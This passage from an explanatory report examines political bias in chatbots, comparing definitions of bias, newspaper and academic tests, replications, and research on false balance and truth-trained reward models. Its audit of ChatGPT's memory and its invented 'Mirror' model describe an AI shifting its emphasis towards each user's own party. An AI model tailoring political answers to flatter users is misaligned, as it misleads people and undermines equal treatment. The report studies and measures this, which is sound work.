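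An average effect of zero doesn't guarantee neutrality either, because shifts to the left among liberals and to the right among conservatives can cancel out.

### Must an honest and harmless model lean left?

*On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (July 2025), by Thilo Hagendorff of the University of Stuttgart, treats models' left-leaning bias as a sign that training has worked. Developers commonly aim for models that are helpful, harmless and honest, and Hagendorff argues that harmlessness and honesty both push models to the left. In practice, harmlessness means avoiding hate speech, exclusion and unfair treatment of groups, and these are progressive concerns. Honesty means following the evidence and expert consensus, which people on the far right more often reject on subjects such as climate change and vaccines.

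Hagendorff supports this by citing research that found, for example, that conservatives score lower on average for openness and cognitive flexibility, and that right-leaning governments tend to spend more on the military and have more inequality. Hagendorff concludes that researchers who want to remove the lean are in effect arguing against making models safe.

Good evidence supports one part of this view. Moral foundations theory, a psychological framework, divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity (or sanctity). Liberals emphasise the first two, while conservatives accept those but give the other three more weight than liberals do. Neuman, Coleman and colleagues (2025), in *Amazing, They All Lean Left*, asked seven models to rank the five, and every model put care first and fairness second. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025)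 used 116 short moral scenarios and found that most models favoured care and fairness more than a national sample of Americans did. Each developer's larger models were further from the public than its smaller ones.

People who care about preventing harm can still hold opposing political positions, because they disagree about what counts as harm and who can suffer it. Opponents of abortion think it harms a child, while supporters of abortion rights think banning it harms women. Someone who believes executions deter murder can defend them as preventing harm. Hagendorff counts low military spending as a benefit, but a person who thinks a strong army prevents wars would count it as a danger. Hagendorff's list of outcomes includes inequality, emissions and public health but leaves out economic growth and crime, which many conservatives would want to consider when judging a government.

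"Inclusion" is no easier to apply. When a religious school wants to hire only teachers who share its faith, one side thinks allowing this excludes job applicants, and the other thinks forbidding it excludes a religious minority from public life. Hagendorff's list of values that conservatives favour contains free speech, which many people on the left also favour.

The evidence about right-wing thought concerns averages across people, so it can't show that a particular conservative argument is wrong. A person with a rigid cognitive style may have a good case for lower taxes. A model that gave that case less care because of who tends to make it would be discriminating in much the way Friedman and Nissenbaum described.

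Hagendorff also concedes that current training leaves out loyalty, authority and sanctity. This weakens the claim that a well-trained model *must* lean left. If the lean comes partly from developers' choice of values, a different choice could produce a model that is still honest and avoids harm but leans less. Neuman and colleagues found that models already show some variation. On a dozen scales of political ideology, ChatGPT and Perplexity leaned furthest left, while Gemini had no measurable lean compared with its own estimate of the typical American. Gemini ranked care and fairness first, as the other models did, so those priorities do not determine a model's politics. However, these results rely on models' descriptions of themselves, which may not match how they behave.

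The lean can also disappear when the questions become more concrete. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) compared models' answers to the general principles on a Swiss voting-advice website with their votes on real Swiss ballot proposals. The models looked left-wing on the principles and centre-right on the proposals. One likely explanation is that they reject more proposals of every kind once they see the costs, which puts them closer to parties that defend the status quo.

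Safety training does not create all of a model's political lean, since base models already have a milder one. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) reports that later training leaves a model's internal partisan structure intact.

Hagendorff's argument is most convincing on factual questions. A model should not deny the evidence on climate change to look balanced, and some experiments do link training for truthfulness to a stronger left lean. But many statements in political quizzes are about values, and honesty alone doesn't determine how much inequality is acceptable. *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (2026) points out that such quizzes also don't show whether a model's politics distort its reasoning about claims that evidence can settle.

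Neuman and colleagues defend the lean more cautiously, arguing that it is wrong to call both prejudice and sincere differences in principle "bias", and that holding a position is not the same as being intolerant of others. This is a fair defence of a lean, but it doesn't justify a chatbot writing worse speeches for one side.

### Disclosure instead of neutrality

If every chatbot has some political leaning, developers could disclose it so that users can take it into account. Fisher and colleagues suggest a "political nutrition label", modelled on food labels. It would show a system's leanings on several dimensions, such as economic and social policy, along with information about its training data and the people who built and tested it. Each country and language would have its own version.

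*Understanding political bias and information transparency in the age of AI* (2026) goes further and redefines political neutrality as accurate information with transparent sources. This definition avoids the search for a neutral centre, but a list of citations isn't enough to make the sources transparent. Its author and colleagues followed ChatGPT's web searches and found that it often consulted Wikipedia but rarely cited it. Full disclosure would have to include the sources the system read but didn't cite.

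A label also needs a scale. The sample label by Fisher and colleagues places a system on lines that run from left to right, so somebody must decide where the middle of each line is, although they argue that no point on the spectrum is neutral. A label could avoid this by comparing the system with named reference points, for example by reporting how often it agrees with each party in parliament. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the criteria is a political decision. A government that controlled the label could use it to reward systems that favour the ruling party, but independent organisations would have little power to enforce a label.

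Disclosure can make users more careful, but it can also make them discount well-supported claims. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports an experiment in which 2,144 Americans discussed economic policy with ChatGPT, which tried to persuade them while remaining truthful. It argued for positions that most academic economists share but that the participants initially disagreed with. ChatGPT was less persuasive when participants had first read a warning that it was biased.

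A warning about bias doesn't completely remove its influence either. Fisher and colleagues cite research in which biased models affected the political decisions even of people who had recognised the bias. A warning also shows only which way a source leans, and doesn't supply the facts it left out. A reader who knows that a newspaper supports the rent cap may distrust its praise for the policy, but won't learn that builders applied for fewer permits if the newspaper doesn't report it.

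Most well-known chatbots lean the same way politically, so their users have less choice of viewpoint than newspaper readers, who can buy a rival paper. Fisher and colleagues accept that a politically diverse market does not yet exist. Even in such a market, disclosing a chatbot's lean would not make its treatment of users equal. If a chatbot states that it argues better for abolishing the death penalty than for keeping it, a user who asks for a speech in favour of keeping it still gets a worse speech.

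## One model, several verdicts: where the definitions disagree

A chatbot can have a strong political lean and still write equally good speeches for both sides. Critics who define bias differently will then disagree about whether the chatbot is biased, even if they agree on every fact about its behaviour. Four invented models show how this happens.

### Four invented models

A tester asks each model 100 open political questions, such as whether to abolish the death penalty. Twenty are factual questions on which the evidence clearly favours one side. An answer that presents only the left's side scores −1, one that presents only the right's side scores +1, and one that presents both scores 0. The tester uses an average of zero as the reference point. The tester also asks for essays arguing each side, and repeats the questions from accounts whose owners have told the model which party they support.

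- Coin gives 50 left-only and 50 right-only answers, at random.
- Essayist gives left-only answers to 90 questions and both sides on the other 10.
- Balancer gives both sides equal room every time, even where one of them is factually wrong.
- Mirror mentions both sides every time but gives the better arguments to the user's own party.

On request, all four write equally good essays for either side.

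| | Average lean | Equally good essays | Same treatment whatever the user's party | Both-sides share | Free of slant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin | 0 | Yes | Yes | 0% | No |
| Essayist | −0.9 | Yes | Yes | 10% | No |
| Balancer | 0 | Yes | Yes | 100% | Not on the 20 factual questions |
| Mirror | 0 | Yes | No | 100% | No |

Coin has a perfect average, but every answer it gives is one-sided, so the average doesn't help someone who asks a single question. Essayist would satisfy a fairness researcher who used only paired prompts, but an ombudsman would object to nine in ten of its answers. A statistician's verdict on Essayist depends on the reference. Compared with an electorate that leaned equally far left, the model would have little or no bias.

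Balancer does well on everything the tester can count, and its fault appears only when someone compares its answers with the evidence. Mirror scores zero because the scale is crude. A finer scale would show Mirror tilting left for left-wing users and right for right-wing users, but the tilts would cancel out if the groups were the same size. A tester who used a new account with no history might find nothing wrong with Mirror.

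A model that is unbiased under one definition can be biased under another. Mirror has zero lean but treats the two sides unequally, and Essayist leans despite treating them equally. Coin has zero lean and treats both sides equally, but it is still slanted. A model without slant can also fail the other two tests. Suppose a developer repairs Balancer so that it follows the evidence on the 20 factual questions, and the evidence favours the left on 15 of them and the right on five. The average lean becomes −0.1, although every answer is fair. If the repaired model also refused to write right-wing essays, it would treat the two sides unequally while still answering every open question fairly.

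### The *Washington Post*'s test

*Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026) describes a test the *Washington Post* ran in June 2026 on the models behind six chatbots. The questions came from a survey by researchers at Dartmouth and Stanford and covered subjects such as health care, taxes and the electoral college. The *Post* sent them through the developers' programming interfaces (APIs), without personalisation. In a system prompt, it told each model to write no more than 30 words at a ninth-grade reading level, and to avoid the first person, a title and any mention of the instructions.

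A reporter marked the phrases in each answer that supported a left-leaning or a right-leaning position. Each answer then counted as left-only, right-only or both. The *Post* also asked every model each question five times. A small OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20b, sorted these repeated answers, and its labels matched the reporter's in 98% of cases. The share of answers in each category stayed fairly stable, so the results were not due to chance. But every repetition used the same instructions, so this check couldn't show whether different instructions would have changed the answers.

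GPT-5.5, OpenAI's model, gave left-only answers 80% of the time and a right-only answer once. It favoured abolishing the electoral college, raising taxes on the wealthy, introducing single-payer health care and overturning *Citizens United*, the 2010 Supreme Court decision that loosened limits on corporate spending in elections. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* gives the left-only shares for the other models: 70% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 50% for Arya, 43% for Claude Opus 4.8, 40% for Grok 4.3 and 7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These percentages fit a list of 30 questions, so Claude and Grok differ by a single answer.

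GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek both argued against the death penalty, which most Americans have supported for decades. An ombudsman could call those answers slanted because they gave only one side. A statistician who used American public opinion as the reference could also call them biased because they opposed the majority view. In a country where most people opposed the death penalty, the ombudsman's complaint would still apply, but the statistician's would not.

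A developer's stated politics seem to be a poor predictor of how its model will score. Gab, a right-wing social network, advertises its model Arya as "built with Christian values and conservative principles", but Arya gave left-leaning arguments 12 times as often as right-leaning ones. Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, including a right-only answer on trans rights, but its left-only answers were more common.

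Gemini presented both sides in 93% of its answers. When asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer territory for resources, it was the only model to offer an argument in favour, saying that conquest could strengthen the economy. The *Post*'s method counts this as balance. An editor might think it closer to Balancer's fault, since few people on either side of American politics want such a war.

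All three companies that replied disputed the results. OpenAI said it could not reproduce them, and Google said the same, but only about Gemini's few one-sided answers. Anthropic objected that the test didn't reflect how most people use Claude, which normally has more room to give context. SpaceX (which now owns Grok's developer, xAI), DeepSeek and Gab did not respond.

### Why the published scores look so different

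The *Post*'s figures seem hard to reconcile with the scores developers publish. In a November 2025 test using paired prompts, Anthropic had given models from four of the same companies high marks for even-handedness.

| Company | Left-only answers (*Post*, June 2026) | Even-handedness (Anthropic, November 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 80% (GPT-5.5) | 89% (GPT-5) |
| Anthropic | 43% (Claude Opus 4.8) | 95% (Claude Opus 4.1) |
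| xAI | 40% (Grok 4.3) | 96% (Grok 4) |
| Google | 7% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 97% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |

The levels differ greatly, but both tests rank the four companies in the same order, which would happen by chance one time in 24. This agreement is weak evidence that the tests detect something in common, because the top three scores in Anthropic's test are too close to rank with confidence.

OpenAI's models resemble Essayist. They usually give either side when users ask for it, but GPT-5.5 tends to give one side when users don't specify one. Still, the table compares different versions of each model on different tasks, so it can't show how much of the gap comes from the definition of bias.

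Anthropic's data allow a cleaner comparison, because its graders scored the same models on the same prompts for both even-handedness and opposing perspectives. Grok 4 beat Llama 4 by 30 points on even-handedness but by only three on opposing perspectives. Model version and answer length can't explain the difference, because they were the same for both measures.

The *Post*'s count of answers that gave both sides is closer to the second measure, and Claude's results no longer look contradictory when those two are compared. Opus 4.8 gave both sides in 57% of its answers to the *Post*, compared with Opus 4.1's 46% in Anthropic's test. The tasks still differ, because many of Anthropic's prompts asked for persuasive writing, where a user may not want the other side.

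OpenAI's estimate that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias differs from the *Post*'s 80% because it covers all responses, political or not. If 80% of answers to questions like the *Post*'s are biased, OpenAI's estimate can be right only if answers to such questions make up less than one in 8,000 responses. That is plausible for blunt policy questions with a 30-word limit, which few users set, but much less plausible for political questions in general.

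A change of model version is a poor explanation for Claude's result in the *Post*'s test. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.8, published a month before the test, described the model as substantially more likely than Opus 4.7 to acknowledge opposing perspectives. If that is right, Opus 4.8 should have done better than Opus 4.7 on the *Post*'s test, which measured almost exactly that. Version could matter more for OpenAI, since its published scores are for GPT-5 and the *Post* tested GPT-5.5.

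### A replication that changed one thing at a time

The best evidence on answer length and wording comes from *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a replication on the discussion forum LessWrong. It asked the same versions of GPT and Claude each of the *Post*'s questions five times, then removed parts of the *Post*'s setup in stages and recorded how many answers were left-only.

| Setup | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
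|---|---|---|
| The *Post*'s instructions | About 80% | 38% |
| No word limit | 62% | 17% |
| No system prompt | 34% | 9% |
| No system prompt and no fringe questions | 16% | 0% |

OpenAI couldn't reproduce the *Post*'s findings. This author could, but found that the results depended heavily on the instructions. When the author removed the system prompt and kept the questions the same, GPT's left-only share fell by more than half and Claude's by about three quarters. The word limit is an obvious cause, since 30 words leave little room for a second side, but the rest of the prompt affected GPT even more than the limit did.

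The author tried to find out which sentence had made the answers more political. "Do not give the essay a title" has no political content, but it seemed to matter more than the reading level, perhaps because the word "essay" suggests a text that argues for one side. This explanation is tentative because the differences between these versions were within the margin of error.

Unlike the earlier steps in the table, the last one changes which questions are included. The author kept only those where at least 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one. This removed the question about conquest, for example, since most Republicans would not defend the supposedly right-wing answer. The rule is reasonable, but it is already part of a definition of bias, because it assumes that a model has to represent both sides only when each position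 has substantial support in its own party.

That left 95 answers from each model, and the author had newer models rescore them under stricter criteria. Only 16% of GPT's answers were left-only, but 73% showed at least some preference for the left, for example by presenting both sides and treating one as stronger. A third criterion considered the evidence, framing and conclusion together, and 67% of GPT's answers were at least somewhat left of centre by that measure, with 11% solidly left. Claude had no left-only answers, but 29% of its answers showed a preference for the left, and 16% were centre-left overall.

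The model, prompts and answers were the same each time, so the change from 16% to 73% comes almost entirely from what the scorers counted as bias. This 57-point change is larger than the change of about 46 points from removing the *Post*'s system prompt. Wording and length therefore explain much of GPT's 80%, but a critic who removed their influence could still report either a low or a high rate of bias, depending on the criterion for bias.

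These results have limits. The judges were models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which also developed the two models being tested. The judges disagreed about some answers that mentioned a right-wing argument but gave it little credence. Claude Fable 5 sometimes counted these as "both", and GPT-5.6 Sol didn't. The author, who strongly criticises the *Post*'s article, reviewed a sample of the disagreements and published the code and data. The replication used no paired prompts, so none of the criteria measured equal treatment.

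### When a model has to choose

A commenter on the replication pointed out that a model could always present both sides, yet choose the left-wing policy whenever it had to pick one. Neither a both-sides count nor paired essays would detect this.

Convovo's test before the 2026 midterms required models to name one candidate without hedging. Grok 4.7 usually named the Republican, and GPT-6.1 Sol named the Democrat 97% of the time. According to Bot Mutiny, GPT picked the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, while Grok picked the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones. Neither model was simply predicting the winner or following local opinion.

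The percentages omit refusals, which were common. The Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026) gives the full counts in *AI也有政黨傾向？*. Each model gave 1,437 responses, three for each of 479 races. GPT named a Democrat in 1,082 and refused in 313. Grok named a Republican in 952 and refused in 375. With refusals included, GPT named a Democrat 75% of the time and Grok named a Republican 66% of the time, which is still very one-sided.

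In a second test, Convovo turned off web search and listed the candidates' names and parties. Grok then refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races, while GPT did so in 43. Convovo changed two things at once, so it isn't clear which caused the refusals. The ChatGPT and Grok apps also refused the original question. OpenAI objected that a test through a developer interface doesn't show what people see in ChatGPT, and for this question the objection is sound.

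Grok leaned in different directions in two tests. In the *Post*'s test, its one-sided answers were more often left-wing. A month earlier, Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news, and News Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that Grok's biased answers mostly favoured the right. Updates to Grok may explain part of the difference, but the tasks also differ. A model can argue for left-wing policies in short answers, describe news events in a right-wing way and recommend Republican candidates without contradiction. A claim that Grok leans left or right is therefore incomplete unless the speaker names the task.

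*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* cites earlier work in which the same models gave different political results on multiple-choice and open-ended questions. The order of the questions can matter too. In a widely reported 2023 paper, researchers asked ChatGPT for its own views and those of an average Democrat and an average Republican, and found that it had a liberal bias. AI Snake Oil's *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?* reports that when a critic swapped the order of the two parties, ChatGPT's "opinions" mostly matched the average Republican's.

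### Princeton's audit of real accounts

All of these tests used models that had no information about the user, so they would have missed a model like Mirror. Princeton's audit of 160 ChatGPT users, which ran from October 31 to November 3, 2026, could test for one. The participants lived in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, which all had competitive Senate races. They told the researchers their party and how they planned to vote, but the researchers never passed this on to ChatGPT. Any information it had about their politics came from past conversations.

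A browser extension sent the questions to ChatGPT through each participant's own account, both with memory on and with it off. Some questions were about candidates' positions or local news. Others were about the government's record ("How have the tariffs affected the country?") or were requests for advice, such as how a Texan worried about living costs should vote in the Senate race. The two AI judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, received all of a participant's answers to a question together. They gave negative scores to answers that favoured the Democrats and positive scores to those that favoured the Republicans.

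Besides the shift of about a tenth of a point towards the user's own party, the Algorithms+Elections Project, which ran the audit, reports that turning memory on changed the slant of an answer by 0.12 standard deviations more than ChatGPT's ordinary randomness did. The evidence for this more general effect is stronger. A difference that large would arise by chance in fewer than 1 in 1,000 such studies, compared with fewer than 1 in 20 for the shift towards the user's party.

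In 576 answers to requests for voting advice, ChatGPT made only two outright recommendations, both with memory on. Answers with memory were also 3% shorter and cited government websites slightly less often, according to the Algorithms+Elections Project, as quoted by Nieman Lab. These differences are small, and the researchers attribute the slant to emphasis.

Memory can move ChatGPT's answer towards the user's party without making it more slanted, and an average can hide this. In one published example, a Michigan Democrat whose main concern was protecting democracy got an answer that scored 0 without memory. With memory, ChatGPT recommended the Democratic candidate, and the answer scored −3, the lowest possible score. In another example, the answer to an Ohio Republican who was most concerned about drug prices scored −1.5 without memory and 0 with it, so it moved towards the user's party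 and became more balanced.

This pattern can satisfy one version of equal treatment. Suppose that ChatGPT's memory moves its answers to Democrats a tenth of a point to the left and its answers to Republicans a tenth of a point to the right, and that both groups get answers of similar length, tone and sourcing. A researcher who compared the two groups would find neither at a disadvantage, and the average lean would stay the same if the groups were equal in size. Yet each user would read an answer whose emphasis had moved towards their own party, and an answer that was balanced to begin with would now be slightly slanted.

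The model fails a stricter version of equal treatment called counterfactual fairness, which requires it to give a Democrat the same answer it would have given had that person been a Republican. The audit suggests that it doesn't quite do this. Critics who object to personalised politics need this stricter version, because a model can produce equal results for the two parties while telling each party's supporters what they want to hear.

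The researchers describe the results as preliminary and say the numbers may change. The participants were willing to install an extension that recorded their chats, so they may differ from other users. Turning memory off doesn't make a user anonymous, because a model often still has access to the person's name and approximate location. The audit could therefore underestimate how much ChatGPT's answers depend on who is asking.

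### Separating the definition from everything else

To isolate the effect of the definition, a researcher would need to collect one set of answers and score all of it in every way. Suppose the researcher picks 100 topics and sends each model four prompts on every topic: an open question, a request for a speech on each side, and a demand to choose. Each prompt goes out 20 times from each of three accounts, one with a left-wing history, one with a right-wing history and one with none. That makes 24,000 answers per model. The scoring could work like this:

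| Definition | What the researcher would calculate |
|---|---|
| Statistical bias | The average lean of the open answers and choices, minus a stated reference such as public opinion |
| Equal treatment | The difference in quality between the two speeches, and the difference between the left-wing and right-wing users' answers |
| Slant | How many facts and arguments from a fixed list each open answer includes, and how much room each side gets |

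Every definition would then apply to the same models, in the same week, with the same prompts. Repeating the test with a 30-word limit would show how much length matters under each definition. The limit might badly distort the measure of slant but barely affect the comparison of speeches, since both speeches would be equally short.

The researcher would have to compare rankings, because a lean of −0.3 and an even-handedness score of 95% have no common unit. If the same model came last under every definition, someone choosing a chatbot could mostly ignore the dispute over what "bias" means. The existing evidence is mixed. The *Post* and Anthropic ranked four companies in the same order, but Grok was far ahead of Llama on one of Anthropic's two measures and level with it on the other.

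Each definition would also need several graders, because graders can interpret the same instructions differently, as Claude and GPT-5 did in Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*. With one grader per definition, the researcher could mistake a strict grader for a strict definition. Someone would have to choose the reference and write the list of facts and arguments before seeing any answers, and people with different politics would probably write different lists.

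## Truth against balance: when the evidence favours one side

People with different politics may agree on what a fair answer should contain if the evidence has settled the question, but the tests for bias can still conflict. Someone who treats bias as systematic error wants a chatbot to give the accurate answer, even if it pleases the same party every time, while someone who simply counts sides wants both in every answer, even when one is wrong.

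### Three questions, three definitions

How sharp the conflict is depends on the state of the evidence, and three familiar political questions differ a good deal in that respect.

| | Are humans warming the climate? | Does a minimum-wage rise cost jobs? | Should abortion be legal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of question | Factual, settled | Factual, disputed | Value question with factual parts |
| Statistical bias | Systematic departure from "yes" | Systematic departure from the range of research estimates | Only a gap from a chosen reference, such as public opinion |
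| Unequal treatment | A different answer for users of one party | Stricter scrutiny of the studies one side cites | Better arguments for one side on request |
| Slant | More room for doubters than the evidence supports | Only the studies that suit one side | One side's arguments missing, or its opponents' vocabulary throughout |

On climate, the three definitions of bias mostly agree. The science historian Naomi Oreskes reviewed 928 abstracts of climate papers published between 1993 and 2003 and, according to Nieman Reports, found none that challenged the consensus on human-caused warming. A chatbot that says humans are causing warming and explains why is accurate, can give everyone the same answer, and gives dissent only the little space it merits. That answer would be biased only if bias were judged by counting the sides presented. A user who asks what climate sceptics believe should still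 get a competent account of their views.

The minimum wage is a harder case, which *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* uses to illustrate how two schools of thought predict opposite results. A market-oriented economist expects higher labour costs to reduce hiring, while one who favours intervention expects extra demand or better matching of workers to jobs to sustain hiring. Both effects can occur at once, and their relative size may depend on how much the minimum wage rises and what local employers already pay. An accurate answer therefore gives a range of estimates and the conditions under which they hold.

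*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) reproduces instructions for a chatbot to argue against raising the US federal minimum wage from $7.25 to $15 an hour. The instructions include a Congressional Budget Office estimate that the rise would eliminate 1.4 million jobs. A user who asked for the case against the rise would expect to see that estimate, and quoting it is not an error. An answer to an open question that gave only this estimate would be slanted, because it would leave out what happens to workers who keep their jobs. The estimate is also a poor guide to the effects of a much smaller rise, such as 50 cents.

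No measurement can establish whether abortion should be legal, so unfair treatment and slanted selection matter more on that question than statistical error. Even the name used for the topic can favour a side. The labelling guide in *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) classifies a question about "abortion" as neutral and one about "protecting abortion rights" as left-leaning.

### False balance in climate reporting

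The classic study of false balance, *Balance as bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004), examines news stories about global warming published from 1988 to 2002 in four leading US newspapers, including the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal*. It analyses a random sample of 636 of the 3,543 stories found in a search.

Of these, 340 dealt with whether humans contribute to warming. In 53% of those, the reporter gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans contribute and the view that natural fluctuations alone explain the warming. Another 35% included both views but stressed the human contribution, an approach Boykoff and Boykoff considered closest to the science. About 6% presented only the human contribution, and another 6% stressed doubts about it.

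Coverage in 1988 and 1989 was close to the scientific consensus. From 1990 the gap between the two was statistically significant every year, which Boykoff and Boykoff attribute to the issue becoming more political and to a small group of sceptics whom reporters quoted regularly. They also cite earlier research suggesting that reporters substitute balance for checking claims when they lack the time or expertise to check them. A chatbot's developer may be tempted by the same shortcut, because training a model to mention two sides is easier than training it to weigh them correctly.

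Boykoff and Boykoff define bias as a departure from the general consensus of scientists, and say explicitly that they do not mean partisan bias. Their definition is close to the statistician's, with the consensus as the reference. That consensus became firmer over the period, so giving both sides equal space was easier to defend in 1990 than in 2002.

Their second measure is less convincing. Of 367 articles about how to respond to warming, 78% gave roughly equal attention to options ranging from voluntary to mandatory and from cautious to urgent. Boykoff and Boykoff count this as bias too because, they say, scientists agreed that immediate, mandatory action was necessary. Inkstain's *Boykoff revisited* (2008) objects that they confuse what the science says with what ought to be done. The objection is sound, because climate scientists can estimate how much a cut in emissions would reduce warming,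 but whether governments should impose it also depends on who would pay and how much people today owe to future generations. The 53% is still good evidence of false balance, but the 78% may just reflect reporters covering a political argument.

Newspaper coverage of climate change has since become more accurate. In *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat?*, McAllister, Daly and colleagues (2021) studied 4,856 articles published between 2005 and 2019 by 17 sources in five countries. About nine in ten accurately reported the human contribution to climate change, McAllister says in *Reporting on climate change has become more accurate*. Lab Manager's *Majority of Climate Change News Coverage Now Accurate* lists Canada's *National Post*, Australia's *Daily Telegraph* and Britain's *Daily Mail* among the historically conservative papers whose coverage was significantly less accurate. If a political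 quiz scores belief in human-caused warming as a left-wing answer, a chatbot will score somewhat further left for answering correctly.

### Due impartiality and due weight

British broadcasting law offers one way to avoid false balance. Licensed broadcasters have had to observe "due impartiality" since the 1950s, according to *RT v Ofcom* (2020). The current requirements are in sections 319 and 320 of the Communications Act 2003. Ofcom, the regulator, explains in *Due impartiality and due accuracy* that "due" means adequate or appropriate to the subject and nature of the programme, so broadcasters need not divide time equally or represent every argument.

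A rule quoted by the Euromedia Research Group requires broadcasters to include an appropriately wide range of significant views on major political controversies and to give each "due weight". It also forbids them to misrepresent views or facts. A news programme can therefore report that humans are warming the climate without inviting someone to deny it, while a programme about a new carbon tax would normally need to include the tax's opponents.

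Under Wikipedia's neutrality policy, editors should give each significant viewpoint "due weight", which means covering it in proportion to its prominence in reliable published sources, regardless of its popularity with the public. A theory that a third of the public believes may get one sentence, or none, if reliable sources hardly mention it.

This rule works well for climate and fairly well for the minimum wage, where an editor can check the research. It is less helpful for abortion, because the number of scholars who hold a moral view is weak evidence that the view is correct. The rule also depends on which sources count as reliable. Elon Musk has called Wikipedia an extension of "legacy media propaganda" because it accepts established news outlets as sources. If those outlets shared a slant, an editor who followed them would reproduce it.

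### What happens when the rule becomes a test

Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by Grok, in October 2025 as a more neutral alternative to Wikipedia. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, a study by a team at Ghent University, compared the two by turning Wikipedia's principle into instructions for AI judges. The team collected both encyclopedias' articles on 1,394 politicians who had served in governments around the world, and used experts' ratings of each politician's party on nine dimensions, such as economic policy and LGBT equality. Four models rated every article from −2 (strongly biased against the politician) to +2 (strongly biased in favour).

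| Judge | Grokipedia articles rated neutral | Wikipedia articles rated neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15% | 35% |
| Grok 4 | 66% | 70% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 79% | 87% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 84% | 90% |

All four judges, including Grok, rated Grokipedia as less neutral than Wikipedia. Grokipedia was more favourable to politicians from economically right-wing parties, by 0.22 points for each standard deviation on the economic scale, and less favourable to those from parties that support LGBT equality. Wikipedia was slightly more favourable to politicians from pro-LGBT and pro-immigration parties and showed no clear economic slant.

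The direction of bias in these results is more trustworthy than the amount. Averaged over the four judges, 39% of Grokipedia's ratings and 30% of Wikipedia's were not neutral. Without Claude's ratings, the figures would be 24% and 18%. All four judges gave the same rating only 24% of the time, although their ratings were usually within a point of one another. The researchers had no human ratings to show which judge was applying the standard properly.

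A more basic problem is that each judge assessed one article at a time, without sources to compare it with. Due weight depends on how well an article matches its sources. A glowing article about a minister with an excellent record might be proportionate, while an even-toned article about a minister convicted of fraud might be a case of false balance. Both encyclopedias cover the same politicians, so differences in the politicians' records can't explain the gap between the two. The gap is good evidence that Grokipedia treats the economic right more kindly than Wikipedia does, but it can't show which treatment fits the evidence better.

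The researchers also repeated the test without the definition of neutrality on 100 pairs of articles, and about 86% of the ratings stayed the same. They reasonably take this as reassurance that a definition modelled on Wikipedia's policy had not favoured Wikipedia. The result also suggests that the judges were mostly applying their own idea of neutral writing rather than the definition they were given.

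### Does training for truth make a model lean left?

If the facts favour one side more often, training a model to be truthful might give it a political lean. An experiment in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024) seemed to support this. It tested reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. Three existing reward models trained on people's preferences gave higher scores to left-leaning statements. Preferences mix truthfulness with other qualities, such as politeness, so Fulay and colleagues trained new reward models on truthfulness alone.

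They trained three sizes of Pythia, a family of open base models, to score true answers above false ones, using each of four datasets separately. The datasets contained, respectively, questions that often elicit false answers, claims about subjects in Wikipedia, science questions, and simple facts and falsehoods written by AI. The trained models then scored 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements on matching topics. The left-leaning statements had the higher average score in 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and dataset, and larger models usually favoured them more strongly.

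Fulay and colleagues checked two possible explanations for the left lean. The first was that the truthfulness data might have contained political material. They searched for it with keywords and with GPT-3.5, found it in about 2% of one dataset and less than 1% of the others, and removed it before the main training. The second was style. If false statements and right-leaning ones both contained more words like "not", a model might learn to give that wording lower scores. To test this, they trained a very simple model using only three-word sequences. It reproduced the left lean on the AI-written facts, so style may explain that result, but it showed no clear match with the other three datasets.

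These controls don't establish the cause, because many of the political statements were not factual claims. For example, *PoliticsBench* (2026) quotes the statement that LGBTQ+ people should have the same rights and protections as other citizens. Most people may agree with it, but a dataset of science questions can't show that it is true.

The pattern across topics also fits poorly with the idea that the models had simply learned the facts. The coefficients that Fulay and colleagues report for the truth-trained models add up to a left lean of 0.23 points on labour unions but only 0.07 on climate change, where the evidence is far clearer. The models showed almost no lean on the minimum wage and leaned right by 0.15 on the death penalty.

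Later research makes it more plausible that the lean was already in the base models. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, trained reward models from different base models on identical preference data. Those built on Meta's Llama favoured words about individual achievement and freedom, while those built on Google's Gemma favoured words about love and relationships. The base models already differed in the same way, and the difference was hard to train away. Christian and colleagues did not measure left and right, but a political lean could survive in the same way. Ceron and colleagues found about 2.5 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one in The Pile, the dataset used to train Pythia.

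Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025) found in *Large Means Left* that larger models agreed more with left-leaning parties on the Wahl-O-Mat, a German voting-advice quiz. Larger models may know more facts, but they may also absorb more of the attitudes in their training text, so the effect of size doesn't settle the matter either. Political scores can also change for reasons unrelated to the political content of the training data. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* reports that further training shifted models' results, but that political and non-political data did not differ in their effect.

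Researchers could separate these explanations by training the same Pythia models on the same data with the labels reversed, so that the models reward falsehoods. If learning the truth causes the left lean, the reversed models should lean less to the left, or even to the right. If they lean left just as much, the base model is the more likely cause. Until someone runs this experiment, the 2024 result only weakly supports the argument in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* that honesty pushes models to the left.

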